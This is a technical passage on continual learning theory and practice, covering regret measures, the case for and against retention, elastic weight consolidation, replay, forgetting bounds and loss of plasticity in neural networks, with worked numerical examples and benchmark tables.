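Zinkevich's 2003 paper includes a bound of this kind for ordinary online gradient descent. The proof differs from the one for static regret in a single step. When the comparator stays fixed, the squared distances between learner and comparator cancel from round to round. When it moves, each move can add up to 2*D* times its length, where *D* is again the greatest distance between two allowed points. With gradients no longer than *G*, this gives

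Dynamic regret ≤ *D*²/(2η) + *DP*/η + η*G*²*T*/2

and the usual learning rate, *D*/(*G*√*T*), turns the right-hand side into (*D* + *P*)*G*√*T*. The bound needs convex losses and a bounded convex set of weights, as before. For the sensor, *D*, *G* and *P* are all 1, so the limit is 632. That is far above the actual 0.5 but well below the best fixed model's loss.

With this learning rate, the bound is sublinear only if *P* grows more slowly than √*T*. Someone who knows *P* in advance can choose a larger learning rate and get a bound of *G*√(*T*(*D*² + 2*DP*)), which is sublinear whenever *P* is. For 10,000 rounds with *D* = 2, *G* = 1 and *P* = 50, this lowers the bound from 5,200 to about 1,430. For coin flips, *P* is proportional to *T*, so neither bound is useful.

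The comparator can also change when data are deleted. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model whose owner receives a stream of requests to erase records. In each round the comparator is the model retrained on the remaining records. The paper proves a regret bound of order √*T* + *V*, where *V* is the total variation in those retrained models, without assuming a convex loss. If each request removes only a few records out of many, the comparator should change little.

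### The best model on every interval

Adaptive regret is the learner's largest regret on any unbroken stretch of rounds, measured against the best fixed model for that stretch. Over the sensor's last 10,000 rounds, the best fixed weight, 0.95, has a loss of about 4, while the retrained model has a loss of 1,129. The retrained model's adaptive regret is therefore at least 1,125, even though its static regret over the whole stream is close to zero.

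Gradient descent with a constant learning rate already has a guarantee of this kind. Zinkevich's proof can begin in any round because its only assumption about the starting weights is that they lie in the allowed set. Regret on every interval is therefore at most *DG*√*T*. This bound is weak for short intervals because *T* is the length of the whole stream rather than the interval's. With 100,000 rounds, the bound is uninformative for intervals shorter than about 316 rounds, since regret in a single round cannot exceed *DG*.

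A stronger standard bound limits regret on every interval of τ rounds to order √τ, apart from a factor logarithmic in *T*. To achieve this, the program divides the whole stream into blocks of length 1, then again into blocks of length 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs a new copy of the learner on each block. It predicts with a weighted average of the copies currently running, giving more weight to those with low recent losses. Any interval can be split into blocks whose lengths first grow and then shrink by factors of two or more, so the square roots of those lengths add up to at most a constant times √τ. The method assumes convex losses within a known range and needs about log₂ *T* updates per round, or 17 for a stream of 100,000 rounds.

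Neither measure requires the learner to remember earlier data. If the best model alternates between summer and winter, every return to summer lengthens the comparator's path as much as a move to a new model would. A learner can also have low regret on each season by itself while learning summer from scratch every year.

### The case against retention as the goal

Some researchers think this indifference to the past is correct. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes one objective for all continual learning, which is to maximize long-run average reward under a limit on computation per round. If a forecaster's reward is minus its loss, the objective is to minimize its average loss on future data.

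Kumar and colleagues argue from the premise that a learner should be good at the predictions it still has to make. They think the most common tests of continual learning, which measure accuracy on earlier tasks, may put too much weight on memory.

On this view, old information is valuable only if it improves later decisions. Losing the ability to do a task that never comes back does no harm, so it would not count as catastrophic.

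The next premise is that computation is limited. Without a limit, a program could keep all its data and retrain from scratch after every example. With a limit, remembering leaves less capacity for learning. One example is a network that forecasts electricity prices in a world with two recurring seasons whose rules never change. A large network can learn both seasons and then has nothing more to learn. A small network with room for only one season does better by relearning each season when it returns, so forgetting can be the right policy even when the rules stay the same.

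Finally, a learner can forget something and relearn it when needed. For example, a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it at the start of a year-long project and still do the project well.

If all this is right, retention is a means to an end, and its value depends on what returns and how soon, so a learner benefits from predicting what will return. For example, Kumar and colleagues mention questions about ice cream, which come back every summer. Most of the argument depends on its first premise, which someone who wants the old abilities for their own sake will not accept.

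The long-run average is unaffected by performance over any finite stretch of time, so an agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 rounds gets the same score as an otherwise identical agent that performs well from the start.

### Instability and Transient Error

Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, use the same objective over a finite stream to examine joint training, in which the learner trains on all tasks so far. They argue that most methods against forgetting are attempts to approximate joint training with fewer resources, and that joint training assumes the next example will come from the same mixture of tasks as the past ones. If it does, minimising the average loss over all past tasks is the best preparation for it. Tasks in random order roughly meet this condition.

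Transfer Efficiency compares two learners with the same number of training steps. The joint learner keeps its weights from task to task and trains on a mixture of all the tasks so far. The fresh-start learner resets its weights at the beginning of each task and trains on that task alone. Both are given the task boundaries. Transfer Efficiency is the fresh-start learner's average loss during a task minus the joint learner's, so it is positive when past data help.

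Two quantities determine it. Instability is the gap between the two learners on the current task once both have converged, which is the lasting price of compromising with old tasks. Transient Error is a learner's average loss during the task in excess of its own converged loss, which is the price of getting there. Each learner's average loss is its converged loss plus its Transient Error, and subtracting one learner's from the other's gives

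Transfer Efficiency = −Instability + (fresh-start Transient Error − joint Transient Error)

Now let Δ be a learner's total excess loss over the *N* steps of a task, so that its Transient Error is Δ/*N*. Past data help as long as

(Δ_fresh − Δ_joint)/*N* > Instability

If both learners converge, the totals grow more slowly than *N*, and the left side shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer. The right side does not depend on *N*. If Instability is positive, there is therefore a break-even point, which Lanzillotta and colleagues call the Critical Task Duration:

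*N*\* = (Δ_fresh − Δ_joint)/Instability

### A worked example with quadratic losses

Suppose the kiosk sells 200 cones on every 10-degree day until a hotel opens next door, and 300 afterwards. The best weight is 2 for the first task and 3 for the second. The loss is ½(*w* − *y*)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves the weight a tenth of the way to its target.

When the hotel opens, the fresh-start learner resets to 0. Its distance from 3 after *n* steps is 3 × 0.9ⁿ, so its losses add up to

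½ × 9 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 4.5/0.19 = 23.7

The joint learner starts at 2 and trains on an equal mixture of the two tasks, so it heads for 2.5. Its distance from 3 falls from 1 to 0.5 and stays there. The Instability is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, and its losses above that level add up to 3.2. The Critical Task Duration is therefore

(23.7 − 3.2)/0.125 ≈ 164 steps

The joint learner has a lower average loss than the fresh start only if the second task is shorter than the break-even point. If the hotel had raised sales only to 220, the Instability would be 0.005 and the break-even point about 2,500 steps.

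For quadratic losses in general, the main part of Instability is this gap between the compromise and the current task's best weights. A smaller part comes from noise, because the joint learner's gradients pull towards different tasks from one step to the next. In the example, training on one random example at a time adds about 0.006. (The paper's closed formula for the joint learner's Transient Error omits a cross-term, which the figure of 3.2 includes. After many tasks, that term is small compared with the fresh-start learner's error.)

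A third learner trains only on the current task but keeps its old weights. It starts at 2 and moves toward 3, and its losses total 2.6. After the first step it is always closer to 3 than the joint learner is, so its total loss is lower however long the task lasts. In this example, the joint learner does better than a fresh start because of the weights it carried over, and the stored data only increase its loss.

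Stored data do help if the best weight keeps switching between 2 and 3. After many switches, a joint learner settles near 2.5, with a loss of 0.125 at every step, while the learner that carries its weights over has to move toward the new best weight after each switch. With this learning rate, the joint learner has the lower average loss if each task lasts ten steps or fewer.

### How fast the tasks spread out

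Over many tasks, the result depends on how the best weights move. If they stay within a bounded region, Instability stays bounded too. If they follow a random walk, Instability grows in proportion to the number of tasks *k*, and if they drift at a constant speed, it grows as *k*². Under constant drift, the average of all past solutions lies about halfway along the path, so after 100 tasks the joint learner is moving toward weights that were best about 50 tasks earlier.

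For the random walk, Lanzillotta and colleagues find that the Critical Task Duration approaches a limit that does not depend on the size of the drift. With inputs of unit variance and a learning rate of 0.1, this limit is about 15 steps. A faster walk worsens the joint compromise, but it also moves the best weights further from the fresh-start learner's reset point, and the two effects cancel. This cancellation depends on the reset, so it would not carry over to a learner that keeps its weights.

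At the other extreme, if every task has the same best weights and the same label noise, Instability is zero and there is no critical duration. This is close to the jointly realisable setting used for most forgetting bounds, where remembering old tasks never conflicts with adapting to new ones.

### Images and robot arms

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the theory on two image benchmarks and one in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. CLEAR contains photographs taken between 2004 and 2014, with one task per year. MD5 is a sequence of five unrelated data sets of cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets. MT10 has ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer. The scores below are accuracy or success rate on the current task, averaged over all of training.

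| Benchmark | Length of each task | Fresh start | Joint | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 3,000 steps | 46.5% | 68.1% | +21.6 |
| CLEAR | 12,000 steps | 64.1% | 73.2% | +9.1 |
| MD5 | 3,000 steps | 47.0% | 43.0% | −4.0 |
| MT10 | 500 epochs | 51.4% | 27.4% | −24.0 |

Past data helped on CLEAR, where the tasks changed gradually, and hurt on MD5 and MT10, where they clashed. On CLEAR the benefit shrank as tasks got longer, as the theory predicts. By 12,000 steps the estimated Instability was indistinguishable from zero, so the theory predicts that the benefit will fade without becoming a loss. On MD5 and MT10 joint training was already worse at the only duration in the table, so none of the three benchmarks shows the crossover from benefit to loss.

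A more controlled test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with some of the labels randomly reassigned for each task. Increasing the share of reassigned labels from 10% to 50% raised the estimated Instability from 1.4 to 13.7 percentage points and reduced the benefit of past data at every task length.

Instability explains only part of the results in the table. On MD5 it accounted for an estimated 1.7 points of the four-point deficit, so by their formula, more than half of the deficit came from the joint network learning each new task more slowly. A likely cause is that the joint network splits its training budget among tasks. On MT10 both learners made the same number of updates, but by the tenth task the joint learner was training on ten tasks and the fresh-start learner on only one.

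The main comparison missing from these experiments is with a network that keeps its weights and trains only on the current task. On CLEAR, the fresh-start network begins every year from random weights. Much of the 21.6-point advantage could therefore come from keeping the weights, as in the kiosk example, rather than from the old photographs. Lanzillotta and colleagues recognise that this comparison would separate the two benefits and leave it to future work.

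### A window on the recent past

The Window algorithm, which Lanzillotta and colleagues offer as a proof of concept, lies between remembering everything and starting afresh. The learner carries its weights over from task to task and trains on a mixture of the last *W* tasks. With *W* = 1 it uses only current data, and with an unlimited window it is the joint learner.

On a random walk, a longer window makes the compromise more out of date, at a cost proportional to *W*. It also makes the compromise move less from one task to the next, which saves relearning, and that cost is proportional to 1/*W*. If the two costs are *aW* and *b*/*W*, their sum is lowest at

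*W*\* = √(*b*/*a*)

Longer tasks spread the penalty for relearning over more steps, so *b* falls and the best window shrinks. In the simulations, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 at 10 steps, 2 at 100 and 1 at 1,000. With these windows, the algorithm matched or beat both the joint and the fresh-start learner at every duration. According to the theory, an unlimited window is best when the best weights stay within a bounded region, and a window of one task is best under constant drift.

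The formula for *W*\* requires the statistics of the drift, which were known in the simulations but would not be known for a real stream. A fixed window also becomes wrong when those statistics change. Kumar and colleagues describe a cruder window in their electricity example, where a program trains a new network each month on the previous 12 months of data. They point out that this approach wastes the earlier computation and can never learn a skill that requires more than a year of data.

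Using a window also assumes that the most recent tasks are the best guide to the next one. At the kiosk, the best guide to June is last June, which a three-month window has dropped. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore treat the window as one case of a wider family of methods, in which the learner trains on an explicit forecast of the coming data. If the forecast took the calendar into account, the learner would train on last summer's records again at the right time.

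### When old abilities still matter

The case for retention is strongest when situations recur. If the best weight alternates between 2 and 3, a program that stores both and can identify which one applies has almost no loss, while a learner that only adapts has to readjust after every switch. The average-error objective already accounts for this, because the future tasks it averages over include the recurring ones. But a learner has to select what to keep before it is clear what will recur, and it cannot recover deleted records that turn out to be needed.

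Rare cases are a more serious problem. Suppose a driving system meets a child on the road in one of every 100,000 camera frames. Losing the ability to recognise children would raise its average error by at most 0.001 percentage points, far too little to show up in comparisons like those above. A designer can penalise such errors much more heavily, and the objective of Kumar and colleagues allows any reward function. But the argument that relearning can replace memory still fails here, because the first mistake could kill someone.

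People who use a system, like the financial firm mentioned earlier, also expect it to keep doing what it did before. The loss of an old ability may not show up in the average error. If a model becomes bad at a task, its users may stop asking for it, and the failures then disappear from the data stream. Kumar and colleagues' general framework allows for this effect, but when they apply their objective to supervised learning, they assume that future data do not depend on the learner's predictions.

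Lanzillotta and colleagues accept much of this. They claim to have shown only that full retention is not always optimal, not that it is harmful. They would keep the usual standard where memory matters more than performance on incoming data. They also note that robustness, fairness or worst-case performance could favour other ways of learning.

### Choosing a comparator

The comparator should reflect what the learner is supposed to do. Static regret suits a stream that follows one stable rule. Dynamic regret suits a price forecaster whose old forecasts nobody will use again, and adaptive regret suits a system that has to perform well in every period, including short ones. A driving system needs a separate standard for each condition it may meet, such as the error of the best available model at night or in snow, even if those conditions are rare.

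If the owner who moves from the beach to a ski slope in September has sold the beach kiosk, the model can forget beach sales without harm, and dynamic regret on the slope is a sufficient score. If the beach kiosk reopens in June, the owner should also test each new version of the model on last summer's records, because the owner can't tell from sales on the slope whether the model still works at the beach.

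## How far the theory carries over to neural networks

Most of the guarantees so far depend on properties that deep networks lack. A deep network's loss is not convex, its features change during training, and no small matrix summarises its past data. The main remedies for forgetting in networks approximate the exact ridge update or full retraining, and most of the evidence for them comes from experiments.

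### Where the proofs break down

A network with just two weights, *a* and *b*, in successive layers shows the problem. It predicts *abx*. Suppose the input and the label are always 1, so the loss is ½(*ab* − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit perfectly, but their average, (0, 0), predicts 0. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, and its regret grows by ½ every round. Zinkevich's proof fails at its first step, which bounds the excess loss by the gradient times the distance from the comparator. That product is 0 here, but the excess loss is ½.

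Random starting weights avoid this exact point. Gradient descent usually trains networks well in practice, but there is no proof that it will do so on every stream.

Regret can be bounded without convexity, but the required computation is impossible. A learner can treat every possible setting of the weights as a separate forecaster, as Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm does, and pick one at random each round, favouring those with low past loss. With *M* forecasters and losses between 0 and 1, the standard bound on expected regret is √(½*T* ln *M*). A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 settings, so the bound becomes informative only after about 5.5 million rounds, and the program would have to keep a score for every setting.

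Another route is to study very wide networks, whose weights change very little during training. The output is then nearly linear in the weights, so results for linear models apply approximately. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that such analyses typically rely on infinite width. They also leave out the changes in features that make deep networks useful.

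Even where a matrix like the one in the ridge update would summarize the past well, it would be too large to store. For a language model with three billion weights, it would take 36 exabytes at four bytes per number.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The ridge update minimises the loss on new data plus ½(*w* − *v*)ᵀ*A*(*w* − *v*), where *v* is the old weights and the matrix *A* makes movement expensive in directions that matter to past data. For a network that has converged on its old data, a similar expression holds approximately near *v*, with the second derivatives of the past loss in place of *A*. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps only one number per weight from that matrix. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, give the loss that it minimises:

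*L*(*w*) = *L*_new(*w*) + ½λ Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²

*F*ᵢ is the importance of weight *i*, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice it is the average squared derivative of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight. The coefficient λ sets how much the old tasks count. With *g*ᵢ as the gradient of the new loss, each step changes weight *i* by

−η[*g*ᵢ + λ*F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)]

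EWC adds little computation per step. It stores two numbers per weight, or 24 gigabytes for three billion weights. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, list EWC's extra memory as growing with the number of tasks, because each task adds its own penalty. This growth is avoidable because the penalties on each weight add up, apart from a constant, to a single penalty with the total importance, centred on the importance-weighted average of the weight's old values.

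Dropping the off-diagonal entries of the matrix does more harm. Suppose the earlier two tasks come in reverse order, so that the model first learns input (0.6, 0.8) with label 0 and then input (1, 0) with label 1. The weights start at (0, 0), which already fits the first task. The full matrix for that task has 0.36 and 0.64 on its diagonal and 0.48 off it. Because of the off-diagonal entries, raising the first weight adds no penalty if the second falls to compensate. With the full matrix, any positive λ therefore leads to the joint solution, (1, −0.75). EWC uses only the diagonal, so it never moves the second weight.

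| Penalty λ | Prediction on old task (label 0) | Prediction on new task (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fit) | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| any positive value, full matrix | 0 | 1 |

Here, EWC can improve on one task only by doing worse on the other, even though a single model fits both. In the original order, the first task's matrix is diagonal, and EWC also finds the joint solution. Its success therefore depends on whether the weights that matter to old tasks act separately, which is a strong assumption for a deep network.

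### Replay as partial retraining

Replay mixes stored examples from the past into training on new data. In its simplest form, the program draws *r* old examples at random from its store, adds the new one and takes a gradient step on the average loss:

*w* ← *w* − η/(*r* + 1) × [∇ℓ_new(*w*) + Σ ∇ℓ_old(*w*)]

where the sum runs over the *r* old examples. If the store holds the whole past, the old examples are a fair sample of it, so each step is a small, noisy piece of retraining. The two differ in how they weight the data. After *t* examples, full retraining gives the newest one a weight of 1/*t*, while replay gives it 1/(*r* + 1) on arrival.

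The computation per round no longer grows. With *r* = 50, a stream of a million examples requires 51 million gradient computations, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ for one pass over all past data every round. Memory is a bigger problem than computation, and a program with limited storage needs a rule for which examples to discard.

In *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019) reduce the storage that replay needs by keeping compressed features instead of images. They train an image classifier offline on the first 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then freeze the lower layers, which hold 55% of the weights, and train the upper layers on the remaining images one at a time, with replay. The program can store more than a million compressed images in the space of 20,000 raw ones.

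In a single pass, REMIND was 21.9% more accurate than the best rival method under the same restriction. It came within 1.9% of the best method that could go over each batch many times, and trained in under 12 hours, compared with 65 for that kind of method. But ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so a store of a million holds most of the dataset. The experiment is therefore good evidence for compression but weaker evidence that a small sample of past data is enough.

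### Replay can increase forgetting

Retraining on a small store of past data can even increase forgetting. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression with noiseless, jointly realisable tasks, the setting of most earlier forgetting bounds.

A small version of their construction has 100 old tasks, which all include the input (1, 0, 0) with label 0. One of them also includes (1, 1, 1) with label 0. The learner starts with all weights at zero, so it already fits these tasks. A final task has the input (0, 1, 0) with label 1. The learner fits each task completely with the smallest possible change to its weights.

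Without replay, the weights become (0, 1, 0). The model now wrongly predicts 1 for (1, 1, 1) but is still right about (1, 0, 0), so the average squared error on the old tasks is 0.01. If the program replays (1, 1, 1) during the final task, the weights become (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The model is then right about (1, 1, 1) but predicts −0.5 for (1, 0, 0), which appears in all 100 tasks, so the average squared error rises to 0.25. Replaying both old inputs would have given the joint solution, (0, 1, −1).

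In the general theorem, forgetting shrinks as 1/*T* over *T* tasks without replay, but replaying one badly chosen example keeps it above a fixed positive level. In my small example, a program that stores data points at random is unlikely to pick the harmful one, since (1, 0, 0) is 100 times as common.

 Random choice is not always safe either, as a second theorem shows.

That theorem concerns two tasks. The first has so many independent examples that only one direction in the weights, *p*, remains free, and any error left after fitting it lies along *p*. Fitting the second task projects this error onto the directions that the second task leaves free. If the error had length 1 and *p* makes an angle φ with those directions, the part that then affects the first task has squared length cos²φ sin²φ, which is 0.03 at 10 degrees, 0.19 at 30, 0.25 at 45 and 0.03 again at 80.

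Each replayed example removes some free directions, so φ can only grow. If φ starts near 10 degrees, a little replay moves it towards 45 degrees and increases forgetting, while enough replay moves it to 90 degrees and eliminates forgetting. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that for models with enough weights, some pairs of tasks behave this way on average over random replay samples, even when the number of samples is a fixed fraction of the number of weights.

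They also give conditions under which replay is harmless. If nothing would be forgotten without replay, the replayed examples have zero loss and don't change the update. With two tasks, replay also does not increase forgetting, on average over randomly drawn joint solutions, if the smallest principal angle between the tasks is above 45 degrees. In their experiments, neural networks behaved similarly, and replay increased forgetting on a simple sequence of handwritten-digit tasks.

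### Forgetting bounds that allow nonlinear models

Zheng and colleagues prove bounds for stochastic gradient descent that do not depend on the network's architecture. They define forgetting as the expected increase in loss on new examples from an old task, and split it into three parts:

- the gap between new and training examples of that task at the end of the stream
- the increase in loss on its training examples since the model learned it
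- the gap between training and new examples just after the model learned it

The proofs use stability to bound the two gaps. If replacing any one of a task's *n* training examples would barely change the final model's loss, the loss on training examples is close to the loss on new ones. The proofs assume that the loss's slope is at most *L*, that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, and that the examples within each task are drawn independently.

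The increase on training examples follows from a one-step inequality. If *R* is the old task's training loss and *g* the gradient on new data, then

*R*(*w* − η*g*) ≤ *R*(*w*) − η∇*R*(*w*)·*g* + ½βη²‖*g*‖²

The middle term lowers the old loss when the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it when they conflict. Zheng and colleagues call the sum of these terms over the stream cumulative gradient alignment. The bound doesn't require convexity, but the alignment depends on the path that training takes, so the bound is better for explaining forgetting afterwards than for predicting it.

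The remaining terms depend on the learning rate, which can stay constant at *c*, fall as *c*/*t* and restart with each task, or keep falling across tasks. The next table gives the bounds for convex losses with *c* = 0.01, *L* = β = 1, 10,000 examples and 1,000 steps per task. The last column gives a limit on how far the weights can move during the tenth task, calculated by adding up the learning rates.

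| Learning rate | Bound on each gap, task 10 | Last term of the inequality, after one more task | Furthest movement in task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.002 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Restarts each task | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| Falls throughout | 0.0000002 | practically 0 | 0.001 |

Under the schedule with the best guarantee, the model hardly learns the tenth task. A larger *c* would help, but the convex results hold only for step sizes of at most 2/β.

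For nonconvex losses, the gap bounds cover only the two schedules in which the learning rate falls. When the rate restarts with each task, the bound on the final gap can grow by a factor of about (e*N*)^*p* with every later task, where *N* is the number of steps per task and *p* = *c*β/(*c*β + 1). With *c*β = 1 and 1,000 steps, *p* is ½ and the factor is about 52. Once the formula stops being useful, the bound falls back to *N*/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. That bound is uninformative for losses between 0 and 1 if training takes at least *n* steps, and most networks train for longer.

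Friedman and Meir bound the loss on an old task for any model and any algorithm, as long as the learner draws its model from a probability distribution. The bound is the sum of the training loss on the new task, a penalty for how far the distribution has moved, and a term for how differently models drawn from the old distribution perform on the two tasks. The last term is hard to calculate in general.

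A cleaner result holds for a learner that weights every model by an exponential of its negative total past loss. These weights do not depend on the order of the tasks, so the learner keeps an exact record of the past, much as the ridge update does. If models that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, the bound on each old task's loss does not worsen as tasks accumulate. However, the bound also includes the average loss of the untrained models. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that is an error rate of about 90%, so the bound allows nearly total forgetting. A stronger assumption about the tasks removes this term.

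### From bird species to web pages

Kemker and colleagues ran one of the first broad comparisons of remedies for forgetting, when most tests used MNIST and its ten digits. They added 200 species of birds and 100 classes of sounds, and presented the data in successive sessions. The five methods were EWC, two networks that used stored examples, a network that froze the paths used by earlier tasks, and one with sparse internal activity. They gave the networks similar numbers of weights to keep the comparison fair.

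In tests by Kemker and colleagues, a standard network trained offline on all the data reached 62.1% accuracy on birds and 46.1% on sounds. The incremental methods did well on MNIST but fell well short of offline training on the harder data. The best method varied with the type of data and how new material arrived. Kemker and colleagues concluded that, despite popular claims, no one had solved catastrophic forgetting.

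*TiC-LM* repeats the exercise at a much larger scale. Language models with three billion weights train on web pages from May 2013 and then on the next 113 monthly collections in turn. *TiC-LM* scores every monthly model on every month and subtracts the score of a comparator, a model of the same size trained on all the months together. The score is log-perplexity, the average loss per token (a word or part of one), so an excess of 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher. The following results are for training on 440 billion tokens of general web pages.

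| Method | Excess loss, earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, half of training on the current month | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

EWC removed about a third of the excess loss on earlier months, and replay removed more than 90%. Giving each month an equal share of training comes closest to retraining on all past data, but by the hundredth month only 1% of training goes to new pages, and the model does worse on them. Using half of the training for the current month was a better compromise.

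The comparator trained on only 220 billion tokens, so some of the low figures reflect the incremental models' extra training. When the incremental models also trained on 220 billion, their excess on earlier months was 0.072 without replay and 0.024 with half-and-half replay, so replay removed two-thirds of the excess.

Replaying old data helped with some libraries but not others. On documentation for NumPy, a programming library that existed before the stream began, half-and-half replay cut the excess loss on earlier versions from 0.054 to 0.029. On documentation for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, half-and-half replay raised this loss from −0.020 to 0.020, and equal shares raised it to 0.106. Much of the replayed material predated PyTorch. This fits the account of Lanzillotta and colleagues, in which past data help only as long as they resemble what comes next.

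### Losses that an average hides

Language models also forget during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks how often a model solves each test problem during training, and separates gains from unrecovered losses. Replay reduced those losses in mathematics and coding for openly available models with three to eight billion weights.

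An average over tasks can hide this kind of damage. If a model gains 3% on nine benchmarks and loses 40% on a tenth, the average change is only −1.3%. *CFA* (2026) therefore reports the average over the *k* benchmarks with the worst changes, for every *k*. In this example, the result is −40% for *k* = 1 and reaches the ordinary average of −1.3% at *k* = 10.

*ContinualDrive* (2026) finds a similar problem in planners, the programs that choose a self-driving car's path. In its main experiment, an update to one planner changed success to failure or the reverse in 26–29% of scenarios outside the group it was trained on, but the success rate changed by at most six percentage points. For example, if 27% of outcomes flip and the success rate falls by one point, 14% of scenarios have gone from success to failure.

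The usual baseline for measuring forgetting, a model's score just after it learns a scenario group, was also a problem because it misses any earlier loss. In simulations where the planner controlled the car, the final models scored about the same on earlier groups as they had just after learning them, so measured forgetting was close to zero. But they scored 0.135 lower than the original model had before any updates, and most of that drop had happened by the time the model finished learning each group.

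### Machine maintenance at Bosch

In a factory, old tasks often stay in use. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance, using data from 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations enter production while earlier ones continue, and the machines generate too much sensor data to store in full and retrain on repeatedly.

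Continual learning methods predicted better than fine-tuning on new data, domain adaptation, online learning, and separate models for each configuration. They also reduced maintenance costs, with cost-related indicators more than 40% below those of these baselines. One would expect online learning methods to do worse if they adapted to the newest configuration at the expense of the others, since low regret on the stream doesn't guarantee good predictions on earlier tasks. The 40% figure doesn't show how close continual learning came to full retraining.

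Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, address the storage problem at Bosch by recovering old data from the network. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier for long enough, the weights approach a weighted sum of the training examples nearest the boundary between classes. A related condition holds for some neural networks. Their program searches for inputs that satisfy this condition and mixes these reconstructed examples into training on new data. They report large gains on public image and industrial data and on data from Bosch's production lines.

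The method requires no stored records, but it also shows that deleting records may not remove their contents from the model. If a program can reconstruct training examples from the weights, a company that has to erase personal data may need to change the model as well.

### Networks that stop learning

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose the ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This can't happen to online gradient descent on a convex loss with a constant learning rate and bounded weights, because Zinkevich's proof can start from any round, whatever the learner did before.

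The two-weight network from earlier shows how past training can slow later learning. It starts at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1, and the label is 0 at first and later changes to 1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the closer both get to zero, the more slowly they grow back. The network needs about 21 steps to bring its loss on the second label below 0.01 if it trained on the first for 50 steps, and about 45 if it trained on the first for 5,000. A model with a single weight needs 19 in both cases.

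Larger networks can permanently lose some of their ability to learn. Many use units that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If training makes a unit's weighted input negative for every example, its gradient is zero and it never recovers. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to tell two classes of photographs apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved the networks' ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights.

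Forgetting measures don't detect this failure, because a network that no longer changes forgets nothing. Regret can detect it, because the network's losses on new tasks keep rising relative to those of a comparator that still fits them.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview with the founders of the company Oak Lab, Sutton went further and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The idea has some merit, because an algorithm that can identify little-used units can put new learning there and leave the rest alone. This would protect old abilities in much the same way as EWC does. *TiC-LM* also suggests that forgetting is largely treatable when old data are available.

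But the 2024 experiments tested how well networks learn new tasks, not how well they remember old ones. Chen and colleagues' lower bound also rules out a method that prevents forgetting for every class of models in a single pass with a small, fixed memory. Sutton and Javed themselves argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. If they are right, an agent with limited capacity will have to forget some of what it has learned, and the realistic aim is to choose well what it forgets.

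### What regret can still guarantee

Regret can be measured for any network. It requires only the losses on the stream and a comparator, which in practice is another network trained offline on all the data. Offline training may not have found the best weights, so the result is regret against that particular network. *TiC-LM*'s negative figures show that an incremental model can beat such a comparator. Its table omits each model's loss on the next month, which is the quantity closest to regret as defined here.

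The logarithmic guarantees apply when only a linear last layer learns, by the ridge or forward update, on top of frozen features. Even then, the comparator has the same features. Regret against the best complete network splits into two parts:

(learner's loss − best last layer's loss) + (best last layer's loss − best network's loss)

The theory bounds only the first part. With 1,000 features and *X* = *Y* = λ = 1, the forward bound after a million rounds is about 6,900, or 0.007 per round, excluding the comparator's penalty. If frozen features add 0.02 to the loss per round, the second part is 20,000 by then and grows in proportion to the length of the stream, so improving the features matters more than improving the update.

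Online-to-batch conversion works without convexity or frozen features, as long as the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the learner picks one of its models at random instead of averaging them. For losses between 0 and 1 over 10,000 rounds, the chosen model's expected loss on new data is, with 95% confidence, at most 0.013 above the learner's average loss on the stream. The loss measured while training a deep network therefore gives a bound on its expected loss on new data, but there is no guarantee in advance that the loss will be low.
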